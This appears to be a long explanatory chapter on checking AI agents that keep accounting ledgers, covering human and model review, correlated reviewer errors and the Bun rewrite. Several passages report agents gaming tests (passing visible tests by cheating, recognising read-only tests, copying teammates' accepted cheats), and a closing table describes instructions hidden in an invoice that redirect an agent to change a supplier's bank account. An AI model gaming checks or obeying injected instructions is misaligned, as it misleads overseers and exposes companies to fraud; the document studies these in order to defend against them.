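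*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the same kind of problem with newer models. When the instructions for GPT-5.6-luna said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, but in another experiment only 7% of agents working alone cheated, so the sentence probably explains most of the difference.

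Seeing another agent's cheat had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This is a particular danger in a ledger, where agents look up earlier entries to decide how to handle new ones. An agent writing an entry in April may copy a plug that merged in March. Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Hiding rejected proposals from other agents might help, though Vaid hasn't tested it.

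Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a company can't assume that its model will do the same under different pressure, and stricter instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54% in large codebases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt that stressed validity lowered a cheating rate of more than 50% by about 6 points.

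### Hiding the check or protecting the evidence

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. But the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests helps them do honest work. Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three Claude Code solutions that used a shortcut and still passed both the visible and hidden tests.

Accounting controls are hard to keep secret, since any model trained on accounting textbooks will have learned about the three-way match. A company can still limit what it tells the agent when an entry fails. A message such as "the entry is 800 dollars too high" gives the agent an exact amount to explain away. Sending the entry to a clerk without telling the agent why it failed reveals less, but it also prevents the agent from correcting an honest mistake itself. A reasonable compromise would be to give detailed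 feedback about format and arithmetic, and none about conflicts with outside evidence.

It is more important that the agent not write the evidence used to check its records. Bank statements and warehouse counts should come straight from the source. In its guide to the three-way match, Eco recommends that the person who records a delivery should not also order the goods or approve the payment. Requiring two people to approve a payment follows the same principle. This separation fails if the people or agents involved collude, as in circular trades.

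Companies will need to apply this separation to their agents too. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a set of business agents, one of which resolves discrepancies between deliveries and invoices before the books close. Such an agent should be able to read delivery records but not edit them.

Even with read-only access, the agent may find another way to pass. Zhong and colleagues found that when they made tests read-only, agents could still write code that recognized them. A ledger agent could account for the two missing pumps by citing a different delivery. To prevent this, the system should let each delivered item support only one invoice.

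The agent could also avoid the warehouse count by entering the pumps as a repair service, if the rules don't require a recorded receipt for services. The US Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules*, for example, require one for goods, but for services the responsible office confirms delivery by approving the invoice. The system should therefore take the type of purchase from the order, which the agent must not be able to change.

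### Letting the agent report a difference

An agent that can't explain a difference needs an acceptable alternative to hiding it. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person. This reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Cheating fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

In a ledger, the agent could propose an entry in the suspense account and list the documents that disagree. The company must count this as finished work. If it measures agents by how many invoices they clear, or tells them to empty the suspense account by the end of the month, they will again have a reason to invent an explanation.

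An agent can also put items in suspense to avoid resolving them, so somebody has to review each item and set a deadline for settling it. The account's balance doesn't reliably show how much is unresolved. If one supplier has overcharged the company by 800 dollars and another has undercharged it by the same amount, the balance will be zero while both errors remain.

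## Human review before the merge

A person reviews entries that a rule has blocked and differences held in the suspense account. Many organisations also have a person approve every change, including changes that passed all the automatic checks. At a company with no three-way match, the approver is the last person who could ask whether 12 pumps really arrived.

### Maker-checker approval

Banks and finance departments have long used a rule called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One person, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, must authorise it before it takes effect. This is a form of separation of duties, as is having different people order goods and receive them.

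The checker typically compares the entry's amount, payee and account with the supporting documents, and confirms that the maker had the authority to propose the transaction. A mistake by the maker then gets through only if the checker misses it too, and a dishonest maker needs the checker to collude.

An agent can be the maker, but the company should treat whoever instructed it as a maker too, and have somebody else check the entry. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to enter an invoice and then approves the result. The log shows two names, but the clerk chose the invoice, wrote the instructions and gave the approval.

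Even an independent checker will approve the pump entry if the only supporting document is the invoice, because the entry matches it.

### Code review

The reviewer of a pull request sees the changed lines with a little surrounding code, the author's description and the test results. The reviewer's job is to confirm that the change does what the description claims and doesn't break anything else, and that other programmers will be able to maintain it.

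Early code review was much more formal. *The End of Code Review* traces it to a 1976 paper by Fagan at IBM, who prescribed six stages, from planning to follow-up, and said they took up to 3% of a project's total effort. On one IBM system, inspections found 82% of the known defects, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 8 for unit tests. The 82% figure excludes defects that nobody ever found, so the true catch rate was probably lower.

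Most teams now review code quickly and informally. *The End of Code Review* (2026) summarises studies in which reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intent. One study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The paper cites these findings to argue that coding agents should take over inspection from people.

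### How many errors reviewers find

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, so Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, and a third from a list of every planted issue. The developers believed a machine had written this list.

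| Starting point | Planted issues in the final review (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| A complete list of the planted issues | 100% | 57 minutes |

Experienced developers working alone typically found half of the issues in a short program they could run and test. The figure covers more than wrong results, because at least about two thirds of the planted issues were problems such as duplicated code and misleading comments. Others were bugs, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The estimates are rough because each group had only 24 reviews, and the differences in time were not statistically significant.

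For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by agents that had already passed automated tests. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a program grades by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change.

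The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. They rejected some changes for poor style and others for real faults that the tests had missed, such as breaking unrelated code or not solving the problem. The rejection rate would probably be lower for current agents in normal use, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no agent could respond to feedback.

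The maintainers approved 68% of the 47 human changes, so if all 47 were correct, their false alarm rate was 32%. That probably overstates their error rate, since they worked without their usual automated checks and rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But it shows how much a decision can depend on who reviews the change. Clerks reviewing ledger entries should disagree less often, because a ledger leaves less room for taste.

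Merge rates in public repositories don't measure how well reviewers catch errors. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents (61%) had merged, but nobody knows how many were correct. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found an error, either. According to earlier work summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections in a hand-labelled sample came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

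### Errors the reviewer can't see in the change

A reviewer can find the hexadecimal bug by reading the function that contains it. Other errors become visible only when the reviewer opens something else. For the invented company's invoices, it depends on which documents the clerk has open:

| The clerk reads | An error that becomes visible |
|---|---|
| The entry alone | A pump that costs 40,000 dollars |
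| The invoice as well | The agent typed 4,080 where the invoice has 4,800 |
| The purchase order as well | The supplier charged more than the agreed price |
| The delivery record as well | Only 10 of the 12 pumps arrived |

Code reviewers have the same problem. In Xia and colleagues' price-lookup example, a reviewer would have to read the other agent's code to notice that the new function leaves old prices in the cache.

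A clerk who carefully checks every entry against its invoice may catch nearly all the copying mistakes and none of the pump errors, so the two kinds of error need separate catch rates.

### Trusting the machine's answer

A reviewer may open the right evidence and still not use it. People tend to accept an automated suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

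| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively the rate at which radiologists caught wrong suggestions. They had the image in front of them, and even the most experienced group went wrong on more than half of these cases. The study doesn't provide a rate for a working hospital, because the suggestions were simulated and 30% of those 40 were wrong. At the invented company only 2% of entries are wrong, so a clerk would have more reason to trust the agent and probably look less carefully.

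Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission, where people follow bad advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains both, and describes a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. The pump entry could lead to an error of omission, because the agent never mentions a delivery record and the clerk may not think to look for one.

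Doctors now also approve text that a model drafts, which is closer to approving an agent's record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. These edits don't show that clinicians catch errors, because a doctor might shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that it names the wrong dose.

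### Too much to read

Checking the company's 10,000 daily entries at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, the work of 42 full-time clerks. If the clerks catch half of the 110 plausible but wrong entries, the company pays for about six hours of reading per error caught. That catch rate is optimistic at two minutes per entry, since the developers in Tufano's study needed 42 minutes per program to find half of the issues.

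Few organisations will spend that much on review, so people review less than the rules suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public repositories with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity). Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, which leaves about 16% with any review by a person. The true share could be higher, because someone may have read a change without leaving a comment.

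In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so people don't necessarily pay less attention to agents' work. However, 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on the humans'. Duma and colleagues' category for genuine review also includes comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Counting comments can therefore greatly overstate a repository's human oversight.

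Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Of these, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a person's. They also reported relying less on test coverage and more on working through critical cases themselves. These answers describe intentions, and the respondents are not the people in Duma's data, but it is clearly easier to endorse thorough review than to keep doing it. It also takes longer. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

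Large changes are harder for people to review. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a dashboard rewrite at Google that was too big for any one reviewer to understand. The team tried to split it, but the parts depended on each other and had to wait for reviewers in different time zones, and by the end of the week the main branch was broken.

Boonstra's team also had the opposite problem, a constant stream of tiny approvals. Developers began to click "Approve" by reflex to keep pace with the agents. Boonstra gives no error rates, but clerks at the invented company could easily pick up the same habit because so few entries are wrong.

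### What makes review more effective

Smaller changes are easier to judge. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. More complex code made them more likely to accept an incorrect revision. Labelling the author as human or AI made no clear difference. An invoice entry is already small, so the equivalent mistake in a ledger is batch approval, where a clerk glances at the total and accepts 200 entries with one click.

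**Showing the source beside the record** saves the clerk from looking for it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also warns that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. So the screen should show the warehouse's delivery record, with the relevant line highlighted, rather than the agent's explanation of why the entry is correct.

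Asking reviewers a specific question also helps them find errors. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known and easily detected security flaw. When the experimenters told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant portion found it. A company can't tell its clerks which entries are wrong, but it can ask them "Does the delivery record show 12 pumps?" instead of "Approve this entry?"

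**Asking for the value first** leaves the clerk no suggestion to accept. The clerk reads the delivery record, types the number of pumps that arrived, in this case 10, and only then sees the agent's entry. A program compares the two numbers and flags the difference. This works only if the clerk reads independent evidence, not the invoice.

The support for this method is indirect, because neither Tufano and colleagues nor the mammogram researchers tested a form that hides the suggested value. In Tufano's study, developers who started with ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. That review listed 42% of the planted issues on average, yet their final reviews were no more complete than those of developers who started without one. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they look at an automated review. Typing the value does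 take longer than clicking a button.

**Routing by risk** sends people the entries that most need their attention. The gain can be large, as the following equation suggests:

$$\text{errors caught}=\text{entries reviewed}\times\text{share that are wrong}\times\text{reviewer's catch rate}$$

In the invented example, the three-way match stops 156 entries a day, of which 36 are wrong. Even if each one takes ten minutes to investigate, that is 26 hours of work a day, enough to occupy a little over three clerks. If the clerks resolve all the cases correctly, they spend 43 minutes per error caught instead of six hours. A random sample of 156 entries would contain only about two of the 110 plausible but wrong ones.

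Which entries get human review depends on what the company counts as risky. Many companies require extra approval above a certain amount, which limits the damage from any one mistake. But with a limit of 10,000 dollars, the 4,800-dollar pump entry wouldn't need that approval. Its missing delivery record is a better reason to send it to a clerk.

A company could also train a model to pick out the entries that need attention. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict what would happen to a pull request from the information available when it opened. Their models explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time to merge, apparently because much depends on the team and on who is available. A model trained on reviewers' decisions also predicts acceptance rather than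 correctness, so if reviewers usually approve a certain kind of error, the model will classify it as safe.

### Bun: a million lines and one supervisor

Sometimes a change is too big for people to read, so tests have to do most of the checking. A repository can block merging until every test passes.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the change merged after 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). It added 1,009,272 lines. At the pace of Tufano's unaided developers, who took 42 minutes for programs averaging about 250 lines, one person would need around 2,800 hours to read it, or well over a year of full-time work.

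Sumner mostly supervised the process. When the agents made a mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Other copies of Claude reviewed each piece before it entered the branch. Sumner merged the branch once the whole test suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks.

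The job suited this approach unusually well:

- The tests already existed, and people had relied on them for years. They were written in TypeScript and checked Bun's behaviour from outside, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.
- The agents had a working program to copy. Sumner asked for a close translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible.
- Nobody skipped or deleted a test, which is one of the ways agents have cheated in other experiments.
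- Merging didn't mean releasing. Sumner was confident enough to commit to the new version in May, but users of the stable release got it only in August, with Bun 1.4.

The pre-merge work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner's account is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but outsiders have confirmed parts of it. Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that the tool was already using an unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had said. Prisma, a software company, tried the Rust version in production and found that it no longer had a memory leak and a database deadlock that Prisma had struggled with.

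By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things the rewrite had broken. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had copied an assertion, a line that checks an assumption while the program runs, but this line also did necessary work. Rust keeps this kind of assertion in the debugging version of a program and removes it from the released version, so the released version no longer did that work.

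Another regression occurred because an agent set a storage size to 64 as a placeholder and nobody replaced it with the proper value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed, but the tests evidently never came close to it.

More problems appeared after the stable release. In the September release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), Sumner lists at least eight fixes for regressions in version 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the Rust translation, and version 1.4 also included many new features. But version 1.4.0 also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

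A few dozen known regressions in a million lines is a good result, but the method is hard to apply to a ledger. Bun's tests contained the right answers before the agents began, whereas a new invoice has no earlier answer to compare with. The closest accounting equivalent to Bun's situation is a move to new software, when the company can reprocess last year's invoices and compare every balance with the old books.

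## Using a second AI model as the reviewer

Sumner couldn't read a million lines of code, so he had other copies of Claude review them. Similarly, a company could have a second model read each ledger entry before it merges. The model could read all 10,000 entries a day, work that would otherwise take 42 clerks. How many errors it catches depends heavily on what information it receives with each entry.

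| The reviewer's job | What it receives | Its question about the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | The entry and the correct answer | Does the entry say 4,000 dollars? |
| Checking | The entry and supporting documents | Do the invoice, the order and the delivery record support 4,800 dollars? |
| Judging plausibility | The entry alone | Does 4,800 dollars for 12 pumps look right? |

A model's accuracy at one of these jobs is a poor guide to its accuracy at the others.

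### Grading against a known answer

APEX-Accounting uses DeepSeek-v4-Flash as its grader. Its task is the easiest, because an accountant has already solved the problem and written criteria that each test a single fact. Benchek and colleagues had three experts mark 1,687 criteria and treated the majority's verdict as correct. The model agreed with the majority on 97.1% of the criteria. It caught 839 of the 867 failures (96.8%) and wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the answers had met (2.6%). This inexpensive open-weight model did about as well as the best of the larger models they tried.

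Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro in *MBABench* to grade financial spreadsheets against a reference solution and a list of criteria. When they planted errors in correct spreadsheets, the model caught 50 of 54, including all 11 that affected the accuracy or completeness of the results. On spreadsheets that agents had built, it agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgments. It also caught an agent's formula that added up the wrong quarters but gave the right total by coincidence.

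Five finance and business experts spent more than 700 hours on the criteria, the planted errors and the expert judgments. A company can't prepare an answer for every new invoice, and if it already knew the correct entry, it could post that entry itself. Grading is useful for testing agents on old invoices whose correct entries the company has established.

### Checking against supplied documents

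Without an answer key, the reviewer has to find errors on its own. To build the FIND dataset, financial experts edited real documents so that each contained a contradiction, for example by changing a total in a table. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), GPT-5 found 64% of the planted contradictions and the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 92% on US labour statistics reports to 60% on bond disclosures, which are longer.

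Some of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. A project page for *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, the paper behind FIND, describes a manual check in which 53% of the flags matched the planted error. Experts considered 67% of the flags useful, including those that identified real problems already in the document.

False alarms were a much bigger problem in *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026). Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies, changed one number in some copies, and asked 14 models whether each set was consistent. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements. Seven of these, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement, altered or not, so their perfect catch rate doesn't show that they can tell the two apart. At the invented company, a false alarm rate of 95% would stop 9,310 correct entries a day.

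The models' arithmetic was usually right. Their instructions listed relationships to check, such as whether the parts of a subtotal add up, but the statements left out some of the parts. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and reported a conflict with the stated current assets of 35.0 billion. The simplified statement didn't list the assets that made up the difference. An invoice reviewer could make the same mistake by concluding that goods haven't arrived because their delivery record hasn't arrived yet.

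Claude Sonnet 4 did far better, catching every planted error without a false alarm. But some of the planted numbers were recognizable because they had decimals in statements otherwise written in whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79%, still without a false alarm. The test included only 43 unaltered statements, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%, which would mean about 800 false alarms a day at the invented company. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything, so a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

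### Judging plausibility without evidence

In one common test of unaided judgment, a model reads a request and two responses and picks the better one, so guessing would score 50%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave this test to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The models averaged 92% accuracy on a general set of 400 pairs, but only 71% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

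Comparing two responses is easier than judging a single entry, and many pairs of responses contain clues that a ledger entry lacks. If a model saw the entries for 12 pumps and 10 pumps side by side, with no documents, it could only guess which was correct, because the arithmetic is right and the price is normal in both.

A reviewer without an answer key may also work out its own answer and use that as the key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each reviewing model overrated less accurate models because it marked an answer correct whenever both had made the same mistake. This overrating was often greater when both models came from the same company. Each reviewer also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A company that uses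 a cheap model to review a stronger agent should therefore expect the reviewer to reject some correct entries.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One option is to add a second or third reviewer and trust an entry if they all agree. Software engineers developed a similar method in the 1970s called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This is very reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

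In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Without communicating with each other, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous instructions the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI agents.

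Ron and colleagues had five agent systems, running 23 models, write programs in three languages from the same specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening and were run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs from different agent systems, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

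The most common mistake was a geometry error that is easy to make. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents, working separately, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the wrong entries, and an entry merges only if both miss it. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same entries. Then:

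$$\text{share missed by both}=m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong entries, 9% get past both when $r$ is 0 and 19.5% when $r$ is 0.5. Of the invented company's 110 plausible but wrong entries, one reviewer would let 33 through. Adding a second reviewer would reduce that to about 10 if $r$ were 0, but only to about 21 if $r$ were 0.5.

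Several teams have measured how often AI models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong choices each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Kohli chose items on which people had often disagreed, so the models' error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary text. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for online shops, measured 21 combinations of model and prompt.

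The table applies the formula to correlations from these studies.

| Reviewers | Source | Error correlation | Missed by both if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 20.8% |
| Two from the same model family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 20.1% |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 17.2% |
| Two from different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 16.1% |
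| A leading model and a small open-weight one | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 10.5% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because these correlations cover all errors, not just misses, and none comes from a ledger. Correlations can also be much higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

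The formula also shows that a second reviewer doesn't help catch errors like the one with the pumps if both reviewers see only the invoice. Each reviewer misses every such error, so $m$ is 100%, and both miss all of them whatever the correlation.

### Making the reviewers' mistakes less alike

**A reviewer from another model family** may share fewer of the writer's errors, but the evidence is mixed. In the *SynthAVE* measurements, using a different family lowered the error correlation from 0.53 to 0.34. Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit among leading models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. They don't know why. One possible reason is that some reference answers are wrong, which would make accurate models appear to fail on the same items.

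Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one gave the lowest correlation, but small models also make many more mistakes. On the general set, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of their majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, the mixed group did best, with 71.3%.

Giving the same model a different prompt is easier but seems to achieve little. Hossain and colleagues compared two prompt styles on the general set and found that judges' errors were no more similar when they shared a style. Kohli tried different prompts and step-by-step reasoning, but the nine models were still worth only about two independent votes.

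Giving the reviewer **other source documents** should help most with errors like the pump count, because a reviewer with the delivery record can see that only 10 pumps arrived. Hossain and Kohli gave all their judges the same text, so their experiments don't measure this benefit.

**Recomputing the record without seeing it** is like asking a clerk for the value first. The second agent writes its own entry from the documents, and a program compares the two. This would catch a typing slip unless both agents made it. The experiment by Ron and colleagues tested the same approach in programming and showed that agents working separately can still choose the same wrong method.

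Narrow yes-or-no questions make a reviewer's answers easier to check, but they may not make two reviewers' errors less alike. APEX-Accounting's grader answers such questions very accurately, but it is also given the expected result. Panda's checklist was also specific, and it probably contributed to the false alarms by treating incomplete lists as complete. A question about a delivery record should therefore allow "there is no delivery record" as a third answer. Panda wrote a version of the instructions that warns about missing items but has not yet compared models using it.

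### Majority votes

Voting works well against mistakes that only one agent makes. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and counted a failure only when at least two members failed. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused 56% of all the single programs' failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. In the worst groups, at least two programs still failed on each of 419 inputs.

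In Kohli's main test, the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, but its 21 judges provided only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones.

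A vote can make an error look confirmed when the voters rely on the same faulty document or the same wrong method. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

A majority can also overrule the one agent that has better evidence. Suppose three agents enter the pump invoice and only one has the delivery record. That agent proposes 4,000 dollars and loses the vote two to one. A safer rule is to stop the entry if any reviewer objects and cites a document, and have a clerk read that document.

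Under this rule, every reviewer adds false alarms. If each of two reviewers stops 1% of the 9,800 correct entries, together they will stop up to 196 a day. The number is lower if they tend to flag the same entries, but then they probably also miss many of the same errors.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also mislead a company comparing two agents. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges choose between responses on sets of 100 items, which gave 1,000 votes per set. In one task category, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once.

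### The case for model review

Despite these problems, a model can find errors that people have missed. GPT-5 flagged contradictions in the FIND documents that nobody had planted, including errors in published work. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* reports that 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions on 50 research papers were genuine inconsistencies that the authors had overlooked. The model also found about one previously unnoticed inconsistency per financial document. Experts told Kensho that reviewing just the tables in a company's annual report takes about four hours.

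Model review is also cheap. Panda paid roughly 1 to 5 dollars to check 108 sets of financial statements, which took 10 to 15 minutes per model. At that price, checking 10,000 entries a day would cost about 93 to 463 dollars daily. Invoices may cost less to check because they are shorter than financial statements, but a model that reasons at length could cost more.

Unlike a human reviewer, a model doesn't get tired towards the end of the day or start clicking "Approve" by reflex. However, the models tested on FIND did worse on long documents and on evidence that appeared late in them. This should be less of a problem for a ledger entry with three short documents.

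A model is more useful for checking entries against ordinary text than for noticing that 12 is more than 10, which the three-way match already does. For example, if a buyer explains in an email that the pumps are spare parts for stock, a model can question an entry that records them as repairs. A simple rule could do this only if somebody had first entered that information in a field.

Whether this saves the clerks work depends largely on the false alarm rate. Suppose the model catches 70% of the 110 plausible but wrong entries, or 77 a day, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each entry the model stops. If the model also stops 1% of correct entries, the clerks spend 29 hours a day on stopped entries, or 23 minutes per error caught. If it stops 5% of correct entries, they spend 95 hours a day, or 74 minutes per error caught.

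The model should send these entries to a clerk rather than correct them itself. Kensho points out that a contradiction usually has several plausible fixes, and choosing the right one requires information from outside the document.

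## Detecting manipulated records and collusion between agents

Most of the catch rates so far come from accidental errors or errors that researchers planted. Someone who falsifies a record on purpose can learn which checks the company runs and shape the record to pass them, so those rates may not apply.

At the invented company, for example, the three-way match stops 90% of the entries that overstate a quantity or price, but a fraudster can avoid it by billing for a service. Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If a check has a 90% chance of stopping each false invoice and a rejection has no consequences, a fraudster needs ten attempts on average to get one through.

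Auditors also treat fraud separately from error. An auditing standard from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because people conceal fraud, for example by forging documents or leaving out transactions. Collusion can also make false evidence look persuasive. The international standard-setter IAASB (2025) has revised its fraud standard to require a more focused search for fraud risks, starting with accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

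### Where the falsehood starts

| Origin | Example | What the agent does | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false source document | A fraudster bills for repairs that nobody carried out | Copies the invoice faithfully | The manager of the building that supposedly needed the repairs |
| Instructions hidden in something the agent reads | Text in an invoice file tells the agent to change a supplier's bank account | Obeys somebody with no authority over it | The account already on file, and a call to the supplier |
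| An agent under pressure to meet a target | An agent arranges a sale whose only purpose is to raise revenue | Creates the misleading record itself | Market prices, and the firm's other trades with that customer |

Better models may learn to ignore hidden instructions, but they will still copy a convincing forgery. A more capable agent may also be better at finding dubious ways to meet a target.

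### CoffeeBench

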